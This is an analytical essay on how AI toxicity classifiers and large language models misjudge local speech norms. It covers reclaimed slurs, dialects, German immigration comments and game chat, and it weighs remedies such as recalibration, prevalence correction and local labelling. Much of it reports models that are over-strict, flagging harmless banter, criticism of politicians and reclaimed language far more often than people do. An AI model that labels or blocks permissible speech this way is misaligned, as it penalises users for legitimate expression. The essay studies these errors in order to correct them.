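In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general-purpose models, four moderation systems and Perspective API on 300 English posts. Each post contained a slur against Black people, gay people or women, and at least five members of the relevant community had labelled it. By majority vote, the labellers judged the slur to be reclaimed in about 59% of the posts and derogatory in the rest.

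Cohen's kappa between the systems and the majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Labeling every post as reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system did better, and only when the prompt included definitions. WildGuard, an open moderation model, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, along with nearly all the derogatory ones. Its developers built it to catch harmful requests to chatbots, so this result is mainly a warning against using it for social media posts.

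The systems agreed least with the human labels on the n-word, where the best system reached a kappa of only 0.04. Chance and Chang conclude that the failures harm Black users most. That may be right, but the human labels are also least reliable for that word. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) describes how 21 volunteers produced the labels. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the slur against gay people and 0.21 for the one against women. The systems also did worst on the n-word and best on the slur against women, so some of the gap between communities may come from disagreement among the volunteers rather than from the models.

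That disagreement is also a problem for any platform that wants to follow a single community norm. The volunteers came from networks for AI researchers, a narrow group that one might expect to agree more than most, but they barely agreed beyond chance.

The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the models, because the volunteers judged whether a use was reclaimed assuming the author belonged to the group, while the basic prompt left this assumption out. A longer prompt that included it, along with definitions, brought GPT-4o and Gemma 2 closer to the volunteers but made Llama 3 worse. Perspective had no information about authors, and it generally matched the volunteers' views on what to report more closely when they imagined an outsider had written the post. A labeller that treats every unknown author as an outsider will tend to be too strict with insiders.

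Sometimes a post's text gives clues about the author's identity. In one example from the student project *Qualitative analysis* (2026), someone complains crudely about taking down their knotless braids. Two human annotators took the braids as a sign that the writer was Black and joking at their own expense, so they labelled the post normal. The language models labelled it offensive. The students chose posts that caused disagreement, so the example doesn't show how common this error is.

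### Dialects and less common languages

Toxicity ratings can be too strict or too lenient for people who write in a less common language or dialect. Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2025), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, converted 380 English sentences into 60 language varieties, including Finnish dialects and Kurdish, and had five models rate each version's toxicity from 1 to 5.

Qwen2.5 7B was sometimes much stricter after translation. In Sotho, a group of southern African languages, it gave a higher rating to as many as 59% of the sentences it had rated harmless in English. GPT-4.1 usually did this less than 10% of the time. But all five models also became more lenient about toxic sentences. About half of these got a lower rating after translation, and more than 70% did in Sotho and Kurdish.

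A Sotho speaker could therefore have more harmless comments removed and get less protection from abuse. Changing the cut-off would reduce one error only by increasing the other. Poor knowledge of the language would explain both errors, whereas a strict standard learned in alignment training would explain only the false alarms.

Nearly all of this text came from machine translation or from programs that imitate dialects, so the results may not hold for what people write. In a check on Bengali, two bilingual annotators gave the translated sentences an average rating of 2.46 and the English ones 2.51, which suggests that the translation preserved their toxicity. Faisal and colleagues report no such check for Sotho. The models also had more trouble matching human ratings than staying consistent across dialects. On a scale where 100 means perfect consistency, they scored 57 to 69 against human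 ratings and 83 to 91 across the dialects of a language.

### How errors spread through training

Running a large model on every comment is slow and expensive, so platforms may use one to label a batch of comments and then train a much smaller classifier on those labels. The small classifier learns whatever wording predicts the labels. Random labeling mistakes mostly cancel out during training, but if the large model makes the same mistake whenever a topic comes up, the small classifier learns to make it too.

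In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on comments under the TikTok videos of six German parties. They trained small classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants, using either 3,800 labels from crowd workers or about 25,000 from GPT-5.2 or Qwen3.5. They scored the classifiers on roughly 1,000 comments that several people had labelled.

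The large models were far too strict with comments about border control. People considered about a third of the 51 comments anti-immigrant, while the models labelled 78% to 96% of them that way, depending on the model and prompt. Many of the wrongly flagged comments criticised politicians or policy. One was just a question about who had caused the events of 2015, when Germany let in large numbers of refugees.

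The small classifiers learned this error. For those trained on model labels, border-control comments' share of false alarms was four to five times their share of the test set. For the classifier trained on human labels, it was 2.4 times.

The effect on overall scores was tiny. Only about 11 of the test comments concerned border control, and leaving them out changed the classifiers' macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives both labels equal weight, by at most 0.004. Someone choosing a classifier by its score could ignore the problem, but it might matter to people arguing about border policy. The published counts imply that the classifiers trained on model labels wrongly flagged roughly five or more of those 11 comments. The one trained on human labels wrongly flagged three or four. These numbers are too small to give a reliable rate, but they show that a classifier can score well overall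 and still make frequent errors on one subject.

Training on model labels doesn't always make a classifier stricter overall. Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels made 2.15 false alarms for every miss, almost the same as the 2.13 with human labels. With Qwen3.5's labels, they made 3.23 false alarms per miss. GPT-5.2's labels also produced better classifiers than human labels did in three of four comparisons, and cost $28 instead of $316.

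The wording of the question also affected the large model's labels. When Hakimi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 in a single step whether a comment was anti-immigrant, it labeled 62% of comments about welfare and economic competition that way, while people labeled 33%. When they instead asked separately whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed them negatively, GPT-5.2's figure fell to 34%. The same change made no difference for comments about border control, so the wording explained only some of the errors.

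Model labels also made the classifiers more confident when they were wrong. The classifiers were more than 90% confident in 11% to 30% of their errors with GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% with Qwen3.5's, compared with 2% to 14% with human labels. Many platforms send only uncertain cases to human moderators, so the moderators would see fewer of these errors.

The games company Ubisoft tries to keep a large model's errors out of its training data. In *Unified Game Moderation*, Yang, Tullo and Rabbany (2025) had GPT-4o mini relabel 15 datasets in other languages and kept only the lines where it agreed with the original human label on whether the text was toxic. This prevents the model from overruling people, but it also removes the disputed lines, which probably include much of the rude but harmless speech a classifier most needs to learn from.

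In one German dataset, the filter discarded 69% of the lines and raised the toxic share from 12% to 32%. GPT-4o mini must therefore have labeled about three quarters of the harmless lines toxic, possibly because Ubisoft's definition is broader than the dataset's. Whatever the reason, the remaining lines would overrepresent toxic speech if used to train a classifier. In a Traditional Chinese dataset, the filter instead lowered the toxic share from 14% to 9%.

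### When researchers rely on the labels

Over-strict labels can also make a country's online debate look more hostile than its own people find it. For example, Hakimi and colleagues had both crowd workers and models label the same 5,000 TikTok comments. The table gives the share of comments under each party's videos that each labeller marked as anti-immigrant.

| Party | Crowd | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.5 |
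|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU (conservative) | 24.3% | 31.7% | 41.7% |
| AfD (far right) | 23.3% | 28.1% | 36.5% |
| SPD (social democratic) | 21.6% | 29.0% | 38.2% |
| Die Linke (left) | 20.7% | 22.8% | 31.4% |
| Greens | 19.2% | 15.7% | 28.9% |
| All six parties, including the liberal FDP | 22.8% | 28.1% | 37.3% |

Both models labeled more comments hostile than the crowd did overall, but the excess varied by party, and GPT-5.2's was smaller under the Greens' videos. Hostile comments were twice as common under the conservatives' videos as under the Greens' in GPT-5.2's labels, but only about a quarter more common in the crowd's. The excess was uneven, so subtracting a fixed amount from GPT-5.2's figures would not correct that comparison.

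The sample probably exaggerates the difference in levels, because the researchers deliberately added comments that GPT-5.2 had flagged with the single-step question. But Qwen3.5 was also too strict in an independent check. An expert labelled 120 of the comments and disagreed with Qwen3.5 on 29. In 26 of those, Qwen3.5 had called the comment anti-immigrant and the expert had not.

The same error can distort comparisons between countries. Suppose there are two parliaments, and each country's public considers 5% of its parliament's remarks toxic. A model catches 90% of those remarks in both parliaments, but it wrongly flags 2% of the acceptable remarks in one and 10% in the other, where members speak more bluntly. It would label 6.4% of remarks toxic in the first parliament and 14% in the second. A researcher would report that the blunter parliament was more than twice as toxic, although both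 publics object to the same share of remarks.

Researchers can correct such averages if they have enough local labels to estimate the model's error rates. If the model flags a share q of remarks, the true share is:

p = (q − f) / (1 − f − m)

For the blunter parliament, the corrected rate is (0.14 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.10) = 0.05. The researcher needs separate error rates for each country, and for each party or period if the error rates differ between them too. The correction doesn't help a user whose comment a platform has already removed, because it doesn't identify which flags were wrong.

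### Where platforms check private speech for rudeness

Over-strict labels affect what friends say to each other only where someone moderates those conversations. The clearest case is chat in online games, where friends and strangers often play together.

Roblox, a games platform popular with children, automatically replaces forbidden text with hash marks. In March 2026, it added an AI system that rewrites profanity, so that "Hurry tf up!" might become "Hurry up!" (*Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility*, 2026). The system covers in-game chat between age-checked users in similar age groups and their approved contacts. The original message still counts as a violation, and users who keep swearing face further penalties.

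A labeller that flags "Hurry tf up!" on Roblox is applying the rules correctly, even if players find the message harmless. The strictness comes from the company's policy, which is easier to defend on a service with so many children. A less strict model would not help these players unless Roblox changed the rule.

Xbox has more tolerant rules. It calls "a little trash talk" an expected part of competitive games and advises players to save unsavoury jokes "for people you know will enjoy them". It prohibits threats, hate and personal insults about characteristics such as race, religion or appearance. An earlier version of the rules gave "Get destroyed. Can't believe you thought you were on my level" as an example of acceptable trash talk, according to PC Gamer's *Xbox Community Standards now offers examples of 'trash talk' versus abuse*.

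That taunt is disrespectful, so a model using Jigsaw's definition of toxicity could reasonably flag it, but under Xbox's rules that would be a false alarm. The consequences can be serious. A suspension can stop a player from sending text and voice messages, strikes stay on record for six months, and a permanently suspended player loses their games and account balance. Players can appeal, and the rules describe reviews that start when a player reports something. This should spare most jokes between friends, since a friend who enjoyed the joke has no reason to report it.

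Ubisoft's system checks chat automatically and takes the preceding messages into account. Yang and colleagues report that it identifies an average of 50 players per game per day whose behaviour warrants a penalty, but they give no comparable figure for players it wrongly identifies.

Most private messaging is less exposed. Services such as WhatsApp and Signal use end-to-end encryption, so the company can't run a moderation model over messages on its servers, though it may see messages that a recipient reports. Workplace chat is more open to inspection because the employer usually controls the accounts. Microsoft, for example, sells a compliance tool that can scan Teams messages for harassment and profanity and pass them to reviewers chosen by the employer. A wrong flag there could affect someone's job, but an employer may have a good reason to apply a stricter standard than two colleagues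 would choose.

Misjudging messages between friends therefore does most of its practical harm in game chat, workplace tools and semi-private groups, and in public threads where people who know each other banter in front of strangers. That is still a lot of conversation, but much less than everything friends write to each other.

### False alarms against missed abuse

Abuse in these spaces is common enough that leniency also does harm. Yang and colleagues cite a 2023 report by the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against hate, in which 76% of adults and 75% of younger players had experienced harassment in games. They also report that 20% of players spent less money because of it. These figures are a reason to moderate game chat, but they don't measure how much harassment a stricter labeller would prevent.

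In the opening example, both labellers caught 90% of violations, so the lower false alarm rate didn't mean missing more of them. Usually it does. Suppose a strict labeller catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of harmless comments, while a lenient one catches 60% and wrongly flags 2%. The table shows what the site gets per 1,000,000 comments if it chooses the strict labeller.

| Share of comments that break the norm | Extra violations caught | Extra false alarms | Extra false alarms per extra violation caught |
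|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60,000 | 64,000 | 1 |
| 5% | 15,000 | 76,000 | 5 |
| 1% | 3,000 | 79,200 | 26 |

When 5% of comments break the norm, the strict labeller is the better choice only if missing a violation does more than five times as much harm as a false alarm. A missed threat could easily do that much harm, but a missed swear word almost certainly doesn't, particularly if the false alarm leads to a suspension. A site can therefore justify a strict cut-off for threats and a lenient one for swearing, but not one strict cut-off for everything it calls toxic. A false alarm also does much less harm if it leads to a warning the sender can dismiss than if it removes the comment.

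Telling a model to be more tolerant can also weaken protection. Chance and Chang added a sentence exempting reclaimed language to the policy used by Google's ShieldGemma. The model's estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the drops were 0.15 and 0.13, so the model's tolerance of attacks on Black people rose almost as much as its tolerance of their reclaimed speech.

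## Ways to make a model's labels follow local norms

A remedy for over-strict labels has to match the cause. If a model ranks comments much as local people do but flags too many, moving its cut-off is enough. If its labels answer a different question from the one people had in mind, the fix is to reword the question. If it misinterprets local slang or confuses banter with abuse, someone has to train it on local judgements or let people decide the hard cases. Moving the cut-off and rewording the question are worth trying first, because they take less work and a few hundred local labels are usually enough to check whether they have worked.

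### Recalibrating on local labels

Recalibration changes how a program reads the model's answers and leaves the model itself alone. The program takes the model's probability that a comment is unacceptable and converts it into the probability that a local person would say so:

local log-odds = a + b × model's log-odds

Researchers can adjust the model's probabilities by multiplying their log-odds by b and adding a, with both values fitted to a sample of comments that local people have labelled. Suppose a is −1.5 and b is 1 for remarks between close friends. A remark that the model rates as 70% likely to be unacceptable drops to 34%, and one at 90% drops to 67%. With a cut-off of 50%, the program accepts the first and still flags the second. Each setting needs its own value of a, because a single value would preserve the model's failure to distinguish friends from strangers.

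*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a more general version of this on six models that rated chatbots' answers. With 20 to 320 human labels, the adjusted ratings predicted people's ratings better than the raw ones. Putting labelled examples in the prompt did poorly by comparison. The method needs no access to the model's internals, and it can include features of the text, so a moderator could lower a comment's score for each "you" it contains. But none of the data concerned toxicity, and toxic comments are so rare that a random sample of 20 might contain only one, which is too few to fit an adjustment.

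A calibration from one site may not suit another. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) compared Perspective API's scores with the majority votes of five American crowd workers on each of 3,460 comments from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. The scores were too high on all three sites, but a YouTube comment that scored 0.5 was more likely to be toxic than a Reddit or Twitter comment with the same score. In May 2022, Perspective started returning much lower scores for many comments, so the old calibration no longer applied. Anyone who recalibrates a commercial model has to check the calibration again whenever the provider updates the model.

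Recalibration can't fix a bad ranking, so matching Haiku's flag rate to people's removed most of its false alarms but nearly doubled its misses. Recalibration also copies whatever the local labellers tolerate, so if most of them don't mind a slur against a minority, lowering *a* lets more of those slurs through along with the harmless swearing. A platform can limit this by recalibrating only its labels for rudeness and keeping a fixed rule for hate speech.

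### Correcting a total

Researchers who only want to know how common unacceptable comments are can leave the labels as they are and correct the total, as in the earlier comparison of two parliaments. In terms of sensitivity (one minus the miss rate) and specificity (one minus the false alarm rate), the correction is:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

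*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. For the blunter parliament, where sensitivity and specificity were both 0.9, the formula converted a flagged rate of 14% into a true rate of 5%. It corrects the overall rate but doesn't fix individual labels.

The result depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If that rate were 12% instead of 10%, the same measured rate of 14% would imply a true rate of 2.6%, and if it were 14%, the implied true rate would be zero. The problem is worse for rarer violations. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. If the true share is 0.1%, a false alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the measured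 violations false. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure and applies the correction once the false alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. In the parliament example, the false alarm rate is 71% of the measured rate.

Uncertainty about the error rates makes the corrected rate uncertain too. Suppose researchers estimate the error rates from 1,000 random remarks with human labels, 50 toxic and 950 harmless. Even if they know the flagged rate exactly, the 95% interval around the corrected rate of 5% runs from about 2.7% to 7.3%. Counting the toxic remarks in the human sample, without using the model, gives a narrower interval of about 3.6% to 6.4%. So the correction helps little for a single dataset, and Wu and Resnick similarly advise against relying on a classifier for a one-off estimate when the labels are roughly balanced. The correction becomes useful when the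 same error rates apply to later months for which nobody has collected new labels.

Weak labellers cause two other problems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to barely more than 1. In simulations of antibody surveys, *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) found that the estimate was too high when the true rate was 5% or less and specificity was 0.95 or less, mainly because the method replaces negative estimates with zero.

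The correction also fails if researchers use an average error rate when the rates differ by setting. In this invented example, half the comments are between friends and half are between strangers, and the model misses 10% of violations in both groups.

| | Friends | Strangers | All comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| False alarm rate | 16% | 4% | 10% |
| Flagged rate | 19.7% | 8.3% | 14.0% |
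| Corrected with the average error rates | 12.1% | −2.1% | 5.0% |

The overall estimate is right, but friends appear to break the norm in 12% of their comments and strangers in a negative percentage of theirs. If friends wrote 80% of the comments the next month, the overall estimate would rise to 9.3% even though nobody's behaviour had changed. Using each setting's own error rates gives 5% in every case.

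Such mistakes distort estimates less when the classifier is better. In one of Wu and Resnick's simulations, assuming that the wrong property of the classifier stayed constant produced an estimate of 98% with a weak classifier, when the true figure was 33%. With a strong classifier, the same mistake produced an estimate of 63%, when the true figure was 60%.

### Asking what local people would accept

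Rewording the question takes little effort. A moderator can ask the model, "What share of adults in Iceland would accept this remark from a close friend?" instead of asking whether the remark is acceptable. The new wording specifies the country and the setting, and the model has to predict people's judgments rather than give its own. Ni and colleagues used a similar prompt for hate speech, telling the model to predict how most human annotators would label a post. Asking for a percentage also lets the moderator distinguish a remark that 55% of people accept from one that 95% accept.

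Naming a country in the prompt may help a model follow that country's norms, since models predicted Americans' average ratings of everyday behaviour better than nearly all individual Americans did. But models also underestimate how much norms vary between countries. Hakimi and colleagues cite research in which mentioning a place or a persona changed models' hate speech labels. So adding "in Iceland" will probably change the answers, but it won't necessarily bring them closer to what Icelanders think. Prompts alone often fail to fix a model's errors, so checking whether this one has worked requires labels from local people.

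A model that knows little about a country may rely on a stereotype, for example by assuming that people in a conservative country accept insults against gay people. The platform would then apply a harmful norm that local people may not hold. An accurate prediction can also be harmful if the majority tolerates abuse of a minority, so the platform still needs to ask separately whether a message breaks its own rules. It can also ask what share of the people targeted would object.

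### Written rules or past decisions

A platform with its own standard can put its written rules in the prompt or show the model earlier decisions. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* compared the two approaches on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, using the researchers' own labels. The table shows results for 1,000 random posts. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. Recall means the same as sensitivity. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

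| Labeller | Guidance | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | Written rules | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 | Examples | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | Written rules | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 | Examples | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 | Written rules | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 | Examples | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Bluesky's own system | – | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

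Only about two dozen of these posts broke the rules, so small differences in F1 mean little. The clearer pattern is that with examples, Gemma and GPT-5.6 caught more violations but also raised more false alarms. Detailed rules had the opposite effect, roughly halving the share of posts that models flagged compared with a short definition of each label.

Examples also slowed Gemma to about ten posts a minute, roughly 6.5 times slower than with the full rules, and made labelling 2.7 times as expensive with Gemini and 32 times as expensive with GPT-5.6. Choosing the examples most similar to each post made the results worse, because the models then labelled too many posts as rude.

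A model that learns from past moderation decisions can also learn their mistakes. Of the posts that Bluesky had moderated, the researchers judged only 83.7% unsafe, so about one example in six could teach a model to be too strict. Written rules leave room for interpretation, especially about rudeness. Two researchers reviewed posts that Gemma labeled rude and Qwen 3.5 labeled safe, and they agreed on which model's label was better only 40% of the time.

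Using a specialised safety model does not guarantee that labels will follow local norms. Llama Guard flagged 15.3% of posts from verified organisations, none of which the researchers considered unsafe. Giving it Bluesky's rules reduced this to 4.5%, but the general-purpose Llama 4 flagged only 2.0%. Shieldstral, a safety model designed to follow whatever policy it receives, flagged 34.2% of random posts, compared with 9.7% for the Mistral model it was built from. In these comparisons, extra safety tuning went with greater strictness, although the general-purpose models had also been through alignment training.

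### Retraining on a community's labels

Members of a community can teach a model how they talk by labeling posts. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Black people, Muslims and women. Half of the ratings came from members of the group that a post was about and half from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none, especially in posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people, but they tended to underestimate harm in posts about Asian people.

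The researchers then retrained Llama 3.1 8B on different sets of labels and scored each version against the group members' judgements of 669 other posts.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Perspective API | 58.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, not retrained | 64.3% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini | 69.7% |
| Llama retrained on outsiders' labels | 72.3% |
| Llama retrained on a majority vote of both | 74.9% |
| Llama retrained on members' labels | 75.2% |

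Retraining clearly helped, but most of the improvement didn't depend on whose labels the researchers used. Retraining on outsiders' labels alone produced 8.0 of the 10.9 points gained in accuracy. With members' labels, the model classified two more posts correctly than with the mixed vote. Accuracy also doesn't show whether the retrained model raised fewer false alarms or missed less abuse.

The posts came from a collection of machine-written text, GPT-4o wrote the surrounding conversations, and all the annotators lived in the United States, so an Icelandic platform would have to collect its own labels. The annotators earned at least $16 an hour and spent about 25 to 28 minutes on the task. If each of the 828 took part once, they earned roughly $6,000 in total. A platform would also need staff to train and host the model, and new labels as slang changed.

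Once a model has been retrained on a norm, that norm is hard to remove. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied classifiers built on HateXplain, a public hate speech dataset, and found that three later interventions failed to recover accuracy on contested posts. It concludes that minorities need to be represented when people label the data. Using only the targeted group's labels doesn't fully solve the problem, because members of the group also disagree. In ModelCitizens, agreement among raters ranged from 0.30 to 0.47, depending on the group. A model trained on the majority view among Muslims could still miss what many Muslim women find abusive.

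### Adjusting toxicity sensitivity without retraining

Another approach, which takes fewer resources, is to adjust a finished model to each user's sensitivity. *Beyond a Global Norm* (Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ways of doing this with Llama 3.1 8B. Some changed the prompt, some changed the model's calculations as it wrote, and some chose among several finished replies. All seven brought the toxicity scores of the model's replies closer to those of the replies users had preferred, by 28% to 47%.

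These methods change what a model writes, not how it labels other people's comments, and nobody has shown that the benefit carries over to labeling. Adding instructions and examples to the prompt was the most effective method, but it mostly made replies milder for everyone. Steering the model's internal activations reduced the gap by 35% and better targeted the kinds of toxicity each user disliked. Rewriting the prompt made the match worse for mixed-race users.

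The measure of sensitivity is also doubtful. It averages the Perspective scores of the replies a user has rated, giving more weight to those the user disliked. Suppose someone rates a reply with a toxicity of 0.6 at 20 out of 100 and one with a toxicity of 0.2 at 80. The weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so this person's sensitivity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52. Someone who saw only replies with a toxicity of 0.6, and rated them all at 90, would get 0.60 and so appear more sensitive, despite liking the toxic replies. Diaconescu and colleagues acknowledge that the profiles may partly reflect what people were shown.

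Even with a better measure, personal settings suit individual feeds better than shared threads. Users can reasonably choose to see more swearing in their own feeds, but a thread setting that follows the most tolerant user exposes everyone else to abuse. Diaconescu and colleagues therefore recommend keeping personalisation within wider safety limits.

### Bringing in people and cultural notes

People who know a culture are the obvious judges of its norms, but many platforms have too few of them. In *LLM-C3MOD*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tried to make up for this shortage with cultural notes. For each Korean comment, GPT-4o picked out references that an outsider might miss, searched the web and wrote a short explanation, without saying whether the comment was offensive.

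Three non-Korean moderators judged 12 comments in English translation, first without the notes and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 22% to 61%, or from 8 to 22 correct answers out of 36. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 67% to 92%. The improvement is large, but the researchers picked the comments by hand, and the moderators had already judged them once before seeing the notes. The moderators could also answer "I don't know", which probably explains why their first score was so far below the 50% expected from guessing.

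The full system gave 171 comments, with notes, to three copies of GPT-4o and passed the 28 on which they disagreed to non-Korean moderators. It was right 78% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o alone. Most of the gain came from the 143 comments on which the copies agreed, where accuracy rose from 72% to 78%. On the 28 disputed comments, the moderators' majority vote was right 21 times, compared with about 19 for GPT-4o alone. The system cut the moderators' workload by 84%, but moderators didn't review the 31 comments on which all three copies gave the same wrong answer.

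Korean annotators agreed with the reference labels 89% of the time on average. This isn't a fair comparison, because their votes helped set those labels and they judged easier comments. Still, a platform that can afford local moderators should probably use them for disputed cases.

Cultural notes can also make hostility seem acceptable. In an earlier test, two outsiders marked a call to "root out pro-Japanese collaborators" as offensive, but Koreans didn't, because they widely condemn the people who helped Japan's colonial government. That context is useful for judging a comment about colonial history, but a note explaining that people widely despise a living minority could lead a moderator to approve an attack on it.

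### A small validation study

Whichever remedy a platform chooses, it can check the result with a fairly small study:

1. Draw 400 comments at random within each setting, such as chats between friends, public threads between strangers and parliamentary speeches. For private chats, ask the participants for permission.
2. Have five local people label each comment. Show them the conversation and the relationship between the speakers, and ask exactly the question that the model will answer.
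3. Hide the model's answer until they have finished.
4. Run the model with its prompt and cut-off already fixed, and report the false alarm rate and the miss rate for each setting.

The third step matters because a platform that asks moderators to approve a model's labels will overestimate how well the model follows local norms. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowd workers assign themes to excerpts from community conversations, with or without a model's suggestions. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 against the labels of people who worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who saw its suggestions as plain text. The suggestions didn't save time. The labelling project *WhoSaidIt* (2026) avoided this influence by showing annotators the model's output only after they had made their first judgement.

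With three settings, the study needs 6,000 labels. At 30 seconds each and $16 an hour, that is 50 hours and $800. If 5% of the comments in a setting are unacceptable, its sample contains 380 harmless comments and 20 harmful ones. A measured false alarm rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a difference between 4% for strangers and 10% for friends. The miss rate would be much less certain, because two misses out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 32%.

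The platform can measure misses better by adding comments that a separate classifier rates as risky to its sample, as long as it records each comment's chance of being selected and gives less weight to comments with a higher chance. Dobi and colleagues do this at Pinterest, where the classifier's score affects which items they sample but not how those items are labeled.

The choice of local labellers can change the result. Chance and colleagues cite research in which models trained on the same texts performed differently depending on the labellers' first language, age and education, so a panel should vary in all three. A random panel of five often misses people from the groups that comments target. The platform should therefore recruit extra labellers from those groups and report their answers separately from the majority vote.
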